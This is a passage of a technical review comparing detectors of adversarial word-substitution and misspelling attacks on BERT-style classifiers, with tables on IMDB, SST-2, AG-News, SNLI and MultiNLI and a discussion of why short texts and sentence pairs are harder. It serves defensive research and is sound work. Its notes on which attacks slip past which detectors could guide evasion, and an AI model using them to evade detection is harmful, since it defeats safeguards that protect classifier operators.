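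The defence of balanced sets also assumes that the authentic texts in the test resemble those the operator receives. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) shows how badly this assumption can fail in a related task, distinguishing machine-written from human texts. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts, one detector flagged 98% of them after invisible characters were inserted. Synonym swaps, however, left the false positive rate at 1% or less for all nine detectors. A company whose customers write differently from IMDB reviewers would therefore need to measure the false positive rate on its own texts.

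### Results at low false positive rates

Yoo and colleagues hoped for a stricter standard, but four years later Zhu and colleagues still report recall at a false positive rate of 10%, which they call a "low false-alarm constraint". On IMDB reviews attacked with TextFooler, their detector RTD-Guard has a recall of 98.5%, compared with 96.6% for RDE. If 1% of texts are attacked, this difference raises precision only from 8.9% to 9.0%. RTD-Guard may have a larger lead at stricter thresholds, but the published table does not show whether it does.

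The average results across more attacks are worse. With RoBERTa as the victim model, the best detector that Colombo and colleagues tested had an average false positive rate of 29.0% at 90% recall. Precision is then 76% on a balanced set, but 3% when only 1% of texts are attacked. Colombo and colleagues recommend the area under the precision-recall curve for imbalanced situations. But on a balanced test set, that area reflects precision when half the texts are attacked, so a reader has to recalculate the curve for rarer attacks.

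Few recent studies measure how well detectors catch attacked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) did so in *From Insight to Exploit*. Their two attacks used language models to rewrite spam, hate speech and false claims so that other language models misclassified them. At a 1% false positive rate, perplexity detectors missed more than three quarters of the attacked texts in every setting. This is weak evidence about RDE or RTD-Guard, which use other signals.

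Researchers who study machine-written text have gone further in reporting results at strict thresholds. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) reports an average recall of 80.8% at a false positive rate of 1% for its detector, REACT, with the threshold chosen on the test set itself. A text-attack detector with the same rates would have a precision of 45% at a prevalence of 1%. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) compares detectors of Chinese machine-written text at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Scores were generally lowest at 1%, and F1 fell more than accuracy.

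### What readers need to calculate precision

If a paper reports only accuracy, precision at low prevalence could be almost anything. Tuck and Verma report an accuracy of 88.7% for GPS on AG-News texts attacked with TextFooler, with RoBERTa as the victim model. If the test set was balanced, recall exceeded the false positive rate by 77.4 points. The detector could have caught every attacked text and flagged 22.6% of the authentic ones, or caught 77.4% of the attacked texts and flagged no authentic ones. At a prevalence of 1%, precision would be 4% in the first case and 100% in the second.

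To let readers calculate precision for their own prevalence, a paper should report:

- recall at several false positive rates, such as 10%, 1% and 0.1%, at thresholds chosen without the test set;
- the numbers of attacked and authentic texts, so that readers can work out the margins of error;
- the source of the authentic texts, and whether they include ones that the victim model misclassifies;
- the share of failed attempts that the detector flags, if attackers are likely to submit them.

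Failed attempts add a term to the formula. If they make up a share q of all texts and the detector flags a share g of them, the precision for attacked texts is pt / (pt + qg + (1 − p − q)f). An operator who also wants to discard failed attempts would count flags on them as correct and add qg to the numerator.

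## Results on sentiment and topic classification

With BERT as the victim model and a threshold that flags 10% of authentic texts, RDE detects 96.6% of the IMDB reviews attacked with TextFooler but only 66.1% of the attacked SST-2 sentences. Both datasets come from film reviews and have the same two labels. Their most obvious difference is length. The median IMDB review has 161 words, while the median SST-2 sentence has 16. This 30-point gap is larger than most gaps between competing detectors, so a detector's average score depends heavily on whether its designers tested it on short sentences.

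### The 2022 benchmark

The table shows the recall, in percent, of three detectors in the benchmark that Yoo and colleagues published in 2022. The victim model is BERT, and the false positive rate is 10%. The attack TextFooler-adjusted produced too few attacked SST-2 sentences to test the detectors on.

| Dataset | Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TextFooler-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
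| IMDB | RDE | 96.6 | 87.8 | 93.8 | 98.8 |
| IMDB | FGWS | 84.6 | 88.2 | 62.1 | 72.6 |
| IMDB | Perplexity | 48.7 | 37.8 | 27.0 | 24.5 |
| Yelp | RDE | 97.9 | 92.7 | 97.1 | 99.8 |
| Yelp | FGWS | 84.6 | 88.9 | 62.4 | 79.7 |
| Yelp | Perplexity | 40.2 | 36.2 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| AG-News | RDE | 95.8 | 88.7 | 96.6 | 98.2 |
| AG-News | FGWS | 82.4 | 91.0 | 64.3 | 63.8 |
| AG-News | Perplexity | 75.7 | 70.8 | 31.2 | 32.8 |
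| SST-2 | RDE | 66.1 | 54.3 | 48.0 | – |
| SST-2 | FGWS | 60.8 | 79.9 | 34.7 | – |
| SST-2 | Perplexity | 31.7 | 29.2 | 22.2 | – |

RDE's recall is at least 87.8% on every dataset except SST-2, where it misses a third of the sentences from TextFooler and more than half of those from BAE. The switch from sentiment to topics seems to matter less, since RDE does about equally well on IMDB and AG-News, even though AG-News has four topic labels and texts about a quarter as long.

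Which detector is better depends on the attack. On SST-2, FGWS is far ahead of RDE against PWWS, but against BAE it scores 34.7%, below RDE's 48.0%. Across the benchmark, FGWS has higher recall than RDE in five of the 30 combinations of dataset, attack and victim model, all involving PWWS. A likely reason is that PWWS often picks rare words such as "odoriferous", while BAE tends to pick common ones.

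An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect would have little reason to prefer either FGWS or RDE on SST-2. Averaged over the three attacks, recall is 58.5% for FGWS and 56.1% for RDE, and FGWS had the advantage of tuning. With RoBERTa as the victim model, RDE has the higher recall, at 64.6% compared with 59.5% for FGWS.

Stricter limits on wording do not help an attack evade RDE. On all three datasets with results for TextFooler-adjusted, which has stricter limits than the original TextFooler, RDE's recall is highest against that attack. FGWS and perplexity do worse against it than against the original. Perplexity comes close to being useful only on AG-News, against TextFooler and PWWS. It catches less than a third of the AG-News items attacked with BAE.

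### RTD-Guard on the same benchmark

RTD-Guard, the detector that masks the five tokens most likely to be replacements, has the best published results on this benchmark. Zhu and colleagues tested it and reran older detectors in 2026, with BERT as the victim model. The next table gives recall, in percent, at a false positive rate of 10%.

| Dataset | Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TextFooler-adjusted |
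|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | RTD-Guard | 98.5 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 96.3 |
| IMDB | WDR | 97.6 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 98.2 |
| IMDB | RDE, new run | 96.6 | 88.2 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| AG-News | RTD-Guard | 97.5 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 100 |
| AG-News | WDR | 96.5 | 94.2 | 91.4 | 94.1 |
| AG-News | RDE, new run | 95.8 | 89.7 | 89.6 | 92.2 |
| Yelp | RTD-Guard | 99.1 | 97.6 | 98.9 | 100 |
| Yelp | WDR | 98.2 | 94.5 | 96.6 | 100 |
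| Yelp | RDE, new run | 95.8 | 83.8 | 90.4 | 92.1 |

Zhu and colleagues count RTD-Guard as having the best scores in 11 of the 12 combinations, including Yelp with TextFooler-adjusted, where it ties with WDR and GradMask at 100% recall. The exception is IMDB with TextFooler-adjusted, where RDE catches 98.7% and RTD-Guard 96.3%. The gain is largest against PWWS, where RDE was weakest. On IMDB, RTD-Guard misses 1.9% of the reviews attacked with PWWS, compared with 7.5% for WDR and 11.8% for RDE.

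On AG-News, a balanced disjoint set could contain only about 340 texts attacked with TextFooler-adjusted, so a detector with 100% recall on that set might still miss up to about 1% of such texts in the long run.

The new run of RDE may also inflate RTD-Guard's lead. Zhu and colleagues' recall figures for FGWS are within a point of the 2022 figures in every combination, but their figures for RDE are up to 8.9 points lower. On AG-News with BAE, for example, RDE's recall is 89.6% in the new run and 96.6% in the original. Zhu and colleagues may have run something like a simpler version of RDE that skips the search for the most tightly packed training texts, since their AUCs on IMDB are closer to that version's. With the 2022 figures for RDE, RTD-Guard still has the higher recall in 11 of 12 combinations, but its average lead shrinks from 6.2 points to 3.0.

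The accuracy reported for the victim model, BERT, also differs on IMDB: Zhu and colleagues list 99.0%, while Yoo and colleagues measured 91.9%. If the 99.0% figure were right, the authentic class would contain very few misclassified reviews, which would make the task easier for any detector that reacts to low confidence. But the nearly identical results for FGWS suggest that the test sets were much the same.

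RTD-Guard's results also depend on the size of its language model. With the smallest version of ELECTRA, its recall falls from 98.1% to 90.9% on AG-News with BAE, and from 98.1% to 92.8% on IMDB with PWWS. RTD-Guard then has higher recall than the original RDE in nine of the 12 combinations, down from 11.

The main gap in the evaluation is that Zhu and colleagues left out SST-2 and used only the benchmark's other three datasets. Earlier detectors did worst on SST-2, except for perplexity against BAE, which did even worse on Yelp. RTD-Guard's good results therefore do not show that it works well on short sentences. It may not, because it masks five tokens, which is about 3% of a median IMDB review but almost a third of a median SST-2 sentence. Hiding a third of an authentic sentence could easily change the victim model's confidence. Fewer masks might work better on SST-2, but that would also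 need testing.

Tuck and Verma also left out SST-2 when they tested GPS in 2025 on IMDB, AG-News and Yelp. They summarise its accuracy as over 85%, but on AG-News texts from BERT-Attack, an attack that takes replacement words from BERT, it scored 84.5% with RoBERTa as the victim model and 83.9% with DeBERTa, a newer model of the same type. An older detector, TextShield, scored 84.6% on the RoBERTa texts. With 1,000 test texts, the margin of error is about two points, so the two detectors performed about equally well on these texts.

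### Other tests that include short sentences

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape*, tested their sharpness detector on SST-2. The table shows AUCs, in percent, for TextFooler attacks on BERT. The Mahalanobis detector corresponds to MLE.

| Detector | IMDB | AG-News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 96.0 | 98.8 | 92.8 |
| RDE | 92.8 | 94.5 | 80.1 |
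| Mahalanobis distance | 91.8 | 85.1 | 83.4 |
| FGWS | 76.8 | 69.2 | 69.1 |

RDE scores 12.7 points lower on SST-2 than on IMDB here, and 10.0 points lower in the 2022 benchmark. The sharpness detector scores only 3.2 points lower on SST-2, and only 0.3 points lower against BERT-Attack. Short attacked sentences therefore contain a usable signal, at least for a detector with full access to the victim model.

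Zheng and colleagues also ran TextFooler-adjusted on SST-2, the combination missing from the 2022 benchmark. All four detectors in the table had low AUCs, between 68.6% and 77.1%. But the results for this attack are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. On AG-News, RDE had an AUC of 67.0%, compared with 97.5% in the original benchmark. Failed attempts left in the test set would produce such a drop, because TextFooler-adjusted fails on about 95% of AG-News texts, but this is only a guess.

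UAPAD did about as well on SST-2 as on the much longer IMDB reviews, and it did best on AG-News. Gao and colleagues measured the following accuracies with BERT as the victim model:

| Attack | IMDB | AG-News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 84.1% | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| PWWS | 81.2% | 94.4% | 82.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 83.8% | 94.9% | 87.4% |

The papers by Gao and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues share several authors, and many of their figures for older detectors are identical, so the two papers should count as one rerun of those detectors rather than two independent ones.

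In a harder test, Gao and colleagues added failed attack attempts to the attacked class. Against TextFooler, UAPAD's accuracy fell to 78.3% on IMDB, 88.6% on AG-News and 80.7% on SST-2. RDE's published results in this test can't be used to compare short and long texts, because five of its six figures for SST-2 are identical to those for IMDB, which looks like a copying mistake.

#### A 2025 rerun with several victim models

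*RedHerring Attack* (2025) separately compares WDR, FGWS and UAPAD on texts attacked with PWWS. Each test set had 1,000 authentic and 1,000 attacked texts, except SST-2, which had 436 of each. WDR used a new classifier trained for each dataset. UAPAD used the disturbance strength that gave the best accuracy for each dataset and victim model, so its results are a best case.

The victim models were RoBERTa, ALBERT, DistilBERT and T5, and BERT was used on Rotten Tomatoes. ALBERT and DistilBERT are smaller relatives of BERT, and T5 is a Google model that produces its answers as text. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the victim models for each dataset. UAPAD has no results for T5.

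| Dataset | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 92.3–94.0% | 88.7–91.5% | 90.8–94.1% |
| IMDB | 80.3–88.2% | 82.2–90.5% | 70.0–77.0% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 55.5–77.1% | 81.8–83.7% | 78.8–81.1% |
| SST-2 | 64.0–80.8% | 63.0–82.3% | 69.4–83.1% |

WDR is more accurate than FGWS on AG-News, where it scores between 92% and 94%. On the short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, WDR's accuracy ranges from 77.1% down to 55.5%, barely better than guessing, while FGWS stays above 81% with every victim model. The ranking of the two detectors therefore depends on the dataset used to test them.

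With both ALBERT and RoBERTa, UAPAD was less accurate on IMDB, which has the longest texts, than on either of the two sets of short reviews. All three detectors did badly on SST-2 with DistilBERT, scoring 63.0% to 69.4%. The detectors work very differently, so the cause is more likely to be that victim model or its attacked texts than any one detector.

Where the studies overlap, their FGWS results can be checked against each other. On SST-2 with PWWS, the recall of FGWS in the 2022 benchmark corresponds to an accuracy of 85.0%, Zheng and colleagues report 82.5%, and the 2025 rerun gives about 82% for three of its four victim models. On IMDB with PWWS, the 2022 figures correspond to 89.1% and the 2025 rerun gives 82.2% to 90.5%, but Zheng and colleagues report only 77.5%. Because of this unusually low IMDB score, theirs is the only one of the three studies in which FGWS does better on SST-2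 than on IMDB.

### Possible reasons for weak results on short texts

Yoo and colleagues suggest that shorter sentences may explain the results on SST-2, and they leave the problem to future work. The comparison between datasets only partly supports this. RDE's recall against TextFooler falls by less than a point from IMDB to AG-News, even though the median length falls from 161 words to 44. Recall then drops by 30 points from AG-News to SST-2, where the median length is 16 words. Length might matter only below some minimum, but AG-News also differs from the other datasets in its subject matter and number of labels.

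#### Fewer words to carry a signal

Detectors have less evidence in short sentences, which contain fewer altered words, but some experiments suggest that they don't need many words. GPS reaches 98% of its full performance when it masks only five words per text instead of 20. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different detector in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*. Their detector masks each word in turn, lets a language model fill the gap with several candidates, and counts how often the victim model's label changes. They found that a large share of the words didn't matter for detection, so they used gradients to skip those words, with no loss in performance.

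These results make it less likely that the number of words is itself the limit. The evidence is indirect, though, because GPS picked its five words from much longer texts. A long review may contain five very informative words, while an SST-2 sentence may contain only one or two.

For FGWS, Mozes and colleagues measured a more specific weakness, which is how much rarer the substitutes are than the words they replace. The table shows this for PWWS against RoBERTa and includes only substitutes that occur in the training set. The frequencies are averages on a logarithmic scale, so the last column gives the ratio of typical counts.

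| Dataset | Log frequency of replaced words | Log frequency of substitutes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 6.9 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| SST-2 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 2.2 |

On IMDB, the substitutes are typically about seven times rarer than the original words, but on SST-2 they are only about twice as rare. Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in units of the standard deviation, is 0.9 for IMDB and 0.4 for SST-2. Including words missing from the training set raises it to 1.0 for IMDB and 0.9 for SST-2. Much of the signal on SST-2 therefore comes from words the victim model never saw in training.

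FGWS caught 76.4% of the IMDB reviews attacked with PWWS but 65.6% of the SST-2 sentences, which fits the smaller frequency gap measured on SST-2. It did worse there even though it flagged slightly more authentic texts (11.4%, against 9.3% on IMDB). The smaller gap reflects the dataset's vocabulary and not simply the length of its sentences. It also can't explain why RDE, which doesn't use word counts, does badly on SST-2.

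#### A larger share of the text changed

TextFooler changes about 6% of the words in IMDB reviews and about 17% in one-sentence film reviews. For a detector that averages over all words, a larger share makes detection easier, while a smaller number of words makes it harder. Suppose a text has n words, an attack replaces a share q of them, and each replacement raises GPT-2's surprise at that word by δ. The average surprise per word then rises by qδ. If the surprise varies from word to word with a standard deviation of σ, and the words are independent, the average varies between texts with a standard deviation of σ/√n. The distance between attacked and authentic texts, in standard deviations, is

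qδ√n / σ.

IMDB reviews average 215 words and the one-sentence reviews in SST-2 average 20, which gives q√n values of 0.89 and 0.75, so the two effects nearly cancel. Consistent with this, perplexity's AUC against TextFooler is only slightly lower on SST-2 (73.1%) than on IMDB (76.9%). The model assumes that words are independent, which is not true of real text, and a single comparison cannot confirm it. Still, the model shows why short texts need not be much harder for every kind of detector.

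For RDE, a larger share of changed words could have the opposite effect, because the changes may move a text so far into the region of the wrong label that it looks like an ordinary text with that label. On IMDB, Yoo and colleagues let TextFooler continue after the label had changed, until the victim model gave the wrong label a probability above 90%. These attacks replace a larger share of the words. With BERT as the victim model, RDE's AUC fell from 97.7% to 94.7%, while the AUC of perplexity-based detection rose from 76.9% to 79.0% and that of FGWS from 87.1% to 87.9%.

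More extensive changes therefore hurt RDE and slightly help detectors based on wording. But the longer attacks also raised the victim model's confidence in the wrong label, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of confidence and the number of changes. The three-point loss is also much smaller than the ten-point difference between IMDB and SST-2. Attacks on short sentences may overshoot the boundary in the same way, because each word has more weight there, but this is still conjecture.

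Gao and colleagues use a similar idea to explain why UAPAD does slightly worse on long texts. They argue that attacks leave longer texts less similar to their originals than shorter ones. TextFooler changes more words in a long review, but those words make up a smaller share of the text. They did not test their explanation, and it conflicts with the idea that short texts are harder because a larger share of their words changes.

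#### Less stable features

The victim model's internal vectors may also be noisier for short sentences, which would make it harder to estimate where authentic texts normally lie. Yoo and colleagues tested part of this by comparing MLE, the plain Gaussian detector, with two improved versions. The figures are recall against TextFooler at a false positive rate of 10%, with BERT as the victim model.

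| Detector | IMDB | SST-2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 86.3% | 33.3% | 53.0 points |
| With kernel PCA | 96.3% | 61.3% | 35.0 points |
| With kernel PCA and outlier removal (RDE) | 96.6% | 66.1% | 30.5 points |

Better estimates of the same features reduce the difference between the datasets from 53 points to about 30, so unreliable estimates account for a considerable part of the plain detector's weakness on SST-2. Most of the improvement comes from kernel PCA. Outlier removal adds 4.8 points on SST-2 and almost nothing on IMDB, which fits Yoo and colleagues' observation that some SST-2 training texts lie far from the rest of their class.

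This experiment doesn't show that short texts cause the unreliable estimates, and it leaves a difference of 30 points unexplained. The plain detector also fails on a dataset of long texts, but only with one of two victim models. Researchers could isolate the effect of length by shortening the same reviews to different lengths and attacking every version.

### Differences between victim models

On Yelp reviews attacked with TextFooler, MLE has an AUC of 66.5% when the victim model is BERT and 96.3% when it is RoBERTa. At a false positive rate of 10%, it detects 41.3% of the attacked reviews with BERT and 95.0% with RoBERTa. The reviews have a median length of 152 words, so short texts cannot explain the weaker detection with BERT.

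| Detector on Yelp, TextFooler | AUC with BERT | AUC with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| MLE | 66.5% | 96.3% |
| RDE | 96.4% | 97.0% |
| FGWS | 87.0% | 86.6% |
| Perplexity | 76.6% | 73.0% |

The other detectors hardly change, so the attacked reviews cannot be much harder to recognise with BERT. RDE uses the same internal vectors as MLE and closes almost the whole gap, so the problem must lie in MLE's estimates of the mean and spread of BERT's vectors. MLE's AUC with BERT is nearly the same for all four attacks, between 66.5% and 67.5%, as we would expect if the problem came from badly scored authentic reviews. Zhu and colleagues found a similar AUC of 65.1% for MLE with BERT, so the failure is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

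On restaurant reviews, a plain Gaussian appears useless with BERT, but with RoBERTa, RDE's extra steps seem to add little to it. Looking at only one model's results would therefore be misleading.

Neither victim model is easier to protect in general. RDE does better with RoBERTa on IMDB and SST-2 but better with BERT on AG-News, as its recall shows:

| Dataset | Attack | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
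| IMDB | PWWS | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| AG-News | TextFooler | 95.8% | 92.9% |
| AG-News | BAE | 96.6% | 89.3% |
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 66.1% | 74.1% |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 54.3% | 67.7% |

The difference for BAE on AG-News is uncertain because RDE's recall with RoBERTa has a standard error of 2.3 points over three repetitions, which gives a margin of about ten points. The differences on SST-2 are far larger than their margins. On that dataset, switching to RoBERTa improves RDE's recall by 8 points against TextFooler and 13 points against PWWS, more than outlier removal does.

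WDR's accuracy varies even more between victim models. In the 2025 rerun on Rotten Tomatoes, it was 55.5% with ALBERT, 60.2% with BERT, 75.6% with T5 and 77.1% with RoBERTa. The margin of error is only about two points. FGWS stays between 81.8% and 83.7% on the same texts, which again suggests that the attacked reviews are about equally recognisable whichever model was attacked. The outputs of ALBERT and BERT may also change sharply when words are removed from short authentic reviews, which would mislead WDR.

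GPS's accuracy differs much less between victim models on AG-News. Against TextFooler, it is 88.7% with RoBERTa as the victim model and 88.4% with DeBERTa. Against BERT-Attack, it is 84.5% and 83.9%. Tuck and Verma generated separate training texts for each victim model, so GPS's classifier could adjust to how each model typically reacts.

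## Results on natural language inference

Detection results for natural language inference come mainly from three studies published in 2022 and 2023. Each item in this task is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the premise may entail the hypothesis, contradict it or leave it open. In one experiment with BERT as the victim model and a false positive rate of 10%, Yin and colleagues found that RDE caught 96.0% of the AG-News items attacked with TextFooler but only 46.3% of the attacked sentence pairs from SNLI.

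### Two sentences and one label

In natural language inference, the label describes the relation between two sentences, so an attacker can change the premise, the hypothesis or both. Yin and colleagues changed only the hypothesis. Liu and colleagues used a word-level attack that could change either sentence. Their published examples include two pairs with one word changed in the hypothesis and one pair with changes in both sentences. Tonni and Dras (2023) reused the same attack programs in *What Learned Representations and Influence Functions Can Tell Us About Adversarial Examples*.

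SNLI hypotheses average about 8 words, so replacing one word changes about an eighth of the hypothesis. Liu and colleagues report an average of 34 words per MultiNLI pair. Jin and colleagues report 11, but this probably covers only one of the two sentences.

An unchanged premise gives a detector more text to examine but also more chances to make mistakes. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the attack changed "store words" to "shopping words" in the hypothesis. FGWS, which replaces rare words, left "shopping" alone because that word occurs 1,153 times in the training set. It instead replaced two rare words in the premise, turning a "memory buffer" into a "memory pilot", and missed the attack.

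Detectors that mask words may also have trouble with inference because it can depend on a single word, whereas a review usually contains several signs of its sentiment. If a detector hides "instrument" in "A man plays an instrument", the victim model can no longer determine whether a premise about a guitar supports the sentence. Its confidence may then fall as sharply for an authentic pair as for an attacked one.

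### Swaps that change the correct answer

The premise "A man plays a guitar" entails "A man plays an instrument". Small changes to either sentence can alter the correct label:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Swap | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man plays a guitar | A man plays an instrument | None | Entailment |
| A man plays a guitar | A man plays a violin | Narrower word in the hypothesis | Contradiction, if he plays only one instrument |
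| A man plays a guitar | A person plays an instrument | Broader word in the hypothesis | Entailment |
| A person plays a guitar | A man plays an instrument | Broader word in the premise | Open |

Suppose an attack replaces "instrument" with "violin", and BERT changes its label from entailment to contradiction. The attack program counts this as a success, even though the substitution changed the correct label and BERT's new label is right. If a detector doesn't flag the pair, its recall falls.

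Attacks can easily make such swaps because they often choose replacements from words that occur in similar contexts, such as "guitar" and "violin". In a film review, swapping these two words would rarely change the sentiment.

An attack that changes both the premise and the hypothesis can preserve the relation between them. In one of Tonni and Dras's examples, the attack changed "figure of speech" to "digit of speech" in both sentences. The phrase is nonsense, but the two sentences still match, so the entailment arguably holds.

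*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a similar problem with universal triggers, fixed strings of words that an attack adds to any input. On inference tasks, the added words also change the input's meaning, so the model's prediction remains correct.

Jin and colleagues asked people to label original texts and the versions attacked by TextFooler. The labels agreed for 92% of short film reviews and 85% of SNLI pairs. With only 100 attacked texts from each dataset, this difference is within the margin of error. Some of the disagreement may also come from the raters, who chose among three labels on SNLI and two on the reviews.

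Yin and colleagues suspect that label changes make detection harder, because a text whose correct label has changed resembles an ordinary text with the new label. They had workers relabel SST-2 sentences that BAE had altered. The workers reported that the sentiment had changed in 59.7% of the sentences the detector missed and 13.6% of those it caught. This supports the explanation for SST-2, but Yin and colleagues did not repeat the check on SNLI.

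Label changes at the rate Jin and colleagues found would not explain most of the misses on SNLI. Suppose 15% of the attacked pairs have a new correct label, and RDE flags only 10% of these, the same rate as for authentic pairs. Its overall recall of 46.3% would then mean a recall of about 53% on the remaining pairs, still far below its 96.0% on AG-News.

### SNLI compared with three single-text datasets

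Yin and colleagues tested six detectors on SNLI, SST-2, Yelp and AG-News. Besides perplexity, FGWS and RDE, they included three others:

- MSP (maximum softmax probability) flags texts to which the victim model assigns its label with low confidence.
- DIST compares a text's distance from training texts with the predicted label to its distance from those with other labels.
- ADDMU, their own detector, combines two measures of the victim model's uncertainty.

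ADDMU's first measure is how much the output probabilities vary when the victim model runs ten times with random parts of the network switched off. For the second, ADDMU masks random words and records how far the probability of the original label falls below 1, on average. It then calculates the share of authentic texts with values at least as high on each measure, and multiplies the two shares. A low product suggests an attack. Yin and colleagues tuned ADDMU and DIST on 100 attacked texts per dataset, which may give these two an advantage.

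The table gives recall (%) on SNLI at a 10% false positive rate, with AUC in brackets. The victim model is BERT. The Pruthi and TextBugger attacks misspell words, and Yin and colleagues did not run FGWS on them because FGWS works at the word level.

| Detector | TextFooler | BAE | Pruthi | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 40.2 (78.0) | 24.8 (68.1) | 54.9 (85.5) | 56.0 (84.3) |
| FGWS | 48.5 (72.2) | 31.2 (67.9) | – | – |
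| MSP | 56.7 (83.6) | 41.4 (71.4) | 22.5 (69.2) | 66.4 (89.0) |
| RDE | 46.3 (81.0) | 41.7 (76.8) | 34.6 (76.5) | 51.8 (83.0) |
| DIST | 37.2 (74.5) | 36.8 (67.9) | 23.6 (65.1) | 50.7 (82.6) |
| ADDMU | 68.9 (89.7) | 48.2 (81.0) | 55.7 (86.0) | 69.0 (90.6) |

The next table compares recall across datasets, averaged over the four attacks. For FGWS, the average covers only TextFooler and BAE.

| Detector | SNLI | SST-2 | Yelp | AG-News |
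|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 44.0% | 27.9% | 40.4% | 53.0% |
| FGWS | 39.9% | 50.3% | 61.0% | 73.9% |
| MSP | 46.8% | 58.7% | 69.5% | 90.6% |
| RDE | 43.6% | 55.2% | 64.0% | 91.5% |
| DIST | 37.1% | 59.1% | 69.7% | 90.5% |
| ADDMU | 60.5% | 60.6% | 75.2% | 97.8% |

Yin and colleagues conclude that attacks on sentence pairs are generally harder to detect. The comparison with AG-News clearly supports this, since every detector has a higher average there than on SNLI. The comparison with SST-2 depends on the detector. FGWS, MSP, RDE and DIST do 10 to 22 points worse on SNLI, ADDMU does equally well on both, and perplexity does 16 points better on SNLI.

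The drop in RDE's recall from SST-2 to SNLI also depends on the attack. It is 16.6 points against TextFooler but only 2.5 points against BAE. The SST-2 set for BAE had 412 attacked sentences, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

The Yelp results are hard to interpret. RDE's recall against TextFooler is 72.0% here but 97.9% in the 2022 benchmark. The two studies' results are nearly the same on AG-News and differ by only about three points on SST-2, so something specific to the Yelp model or texts may have lowered the scores.

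Both of ADDMU's measures detect fewer attacks on sentence pairs than on news text, and masking declines more. Against TextFooler, masking alone detects 98.9% of attacked items on AG-News but only 59.6% on SNLI, while switching off parts of the network detects 82.0% and 65.1%. Against Pruthi's misspellings on SNLI, masking detects just 26.6%, so combining the two measures gives lower recall than the 61.8% achieved by switching off parts of the network alone. Yin and colleagues suggest that inference needs a more sophisticated way of creating text variants. Their results fit the concern that masking a word can also disrupt the model's prediction on an authentic pair.

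All the SNLI results are for BERT because the TextAttack library offered no public RoBERTa model trained on SNLI. Switching from BERT to RoBERTa raised RDE's recall against TextFooler from 62.9% to 73.9% on SST-2 but lowered it from 96.0% to 90.6% on AG-News. The change on SST-2 is about as large as RDE's average gap between SST-2 and SNLI, so a different victim model could considerably change how the two datasets compare.

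### MultiNLI compared with IMDB

Liu and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier with misspellings, word swaps and paraphrases made by translating a text into other languages and back. They used paired, balanced sets and included only texts BERT had originally labelled correctly. The table shows percentage accuracy on IMDB and then on MultiNLI. DISP is an older method that finds suspicious words and tries to restore the originals.

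| Detector | Misspellings | Word swaps | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISP | 89.4 / 75.0 | 77.1 / 61.4 | – |
| FGWS | – | 79.6 / 61.3 | – |
| LID | 91.4 / 73.3 | 84.1 / 58.5 | 90.9 / 61.5 |
| MDRE | 91.9 / 70.2 | 75.6 / 63.2 | 95.1 / 68.1 |

Every score is 12 to 29 points lower on MultiNLI. Guessing gives 50%, so none of these detectors works well against word swaps on sentence pairs. MDRE, the best detector, leads DISP by less than two points, which is within the margin of error for a test set of about 1,300 texts.

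Part of DISP's drop may come from the scoring rule. Liu and colleagues count a success on an attacked text only if DISP's repair restores the original label. On IMDB, which has two labels, any change of label restores the original. MultiNLI has three labels, so a repair can change the label without restoring the original. This counts as a failure, even though the change would have revealed the attack.

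Tonni and Dras repeated the comparison with more detectors. Their own detector, NNIF, uses the training texts that most influence the victim model's prediction. For authentic inputs, these tend to be close neighbours of the input, while for attacked ones they should differ more from the neighbours. A logistic regression learns to separate the two cases. The SHAP detector learns from estimates of how much each word contributes to the prediction. The table again shows accuracy on IMDB and then on MultiNLI.

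| Detector | Misspellings | Word swaps |
|---|---|---|
| FGWS | – | 75.5 / 61.1 |
| LID | 81.4 / 70.4 | 67.5 / 58.4 |
| MDRE | 84.6 / 68.7 | 70.3 / 62.3 |
| RS&V | – | 88.8 / 60.5 |
| SHAP | 81.2 / 61.4 | 76.4 / 69.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 91.7 / 69.7 | 81.5 / 62.1 |
| NNIF | 100 / 74.5 | 89.9 / 73.5 |

NNIF is the most accurate detector on MultiNLI in this table, but it still misclassifies about a quarter of the texts. RS&V, which replaces random words with synonyms, has the largest drop on word swaps, at 28 points. Tonni and Dras used settings similar to those Wang and colleagues chose for single texts, and acknowledge that other settings might suit MultiNLI better.

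The two studies together suggest that the amount of training data explains part of the gap between IMDB and MultiNLI. Tonni and Dras limited each set to 5,000 attacked texts. For word swaps, the IMDB set had 9,627 in the earlier study, so the limit cut it by almost half. The MultiNLI set had 3,240 and was unaffected. LID's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 67.5% on IMDB but stayed at about 58% on MultiNLI, which reduced the gap from 26 points to 9. Other details of the rerun may also have lowered accuracy on IMDB, since FGWS lost four points there although it does not train a classifier on attacked texts.

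### Task, length and ease of attack

Both MultiNLI studies attribute the poor results to the test data, which come from different sources than the training data. Detectors that measure distance from the training texts could mistake unfamiliar authentic pairs for adversarial ones. MultiNLI also has a test set from the same sources as its training data, but neither study reports results on it.

Tonni and Dras also point to the number of labels, which is three in MultiNLI and two in IMDB. This alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because AG-News has four labels and is the easiest dataset in Yin and colleagues' comparison.

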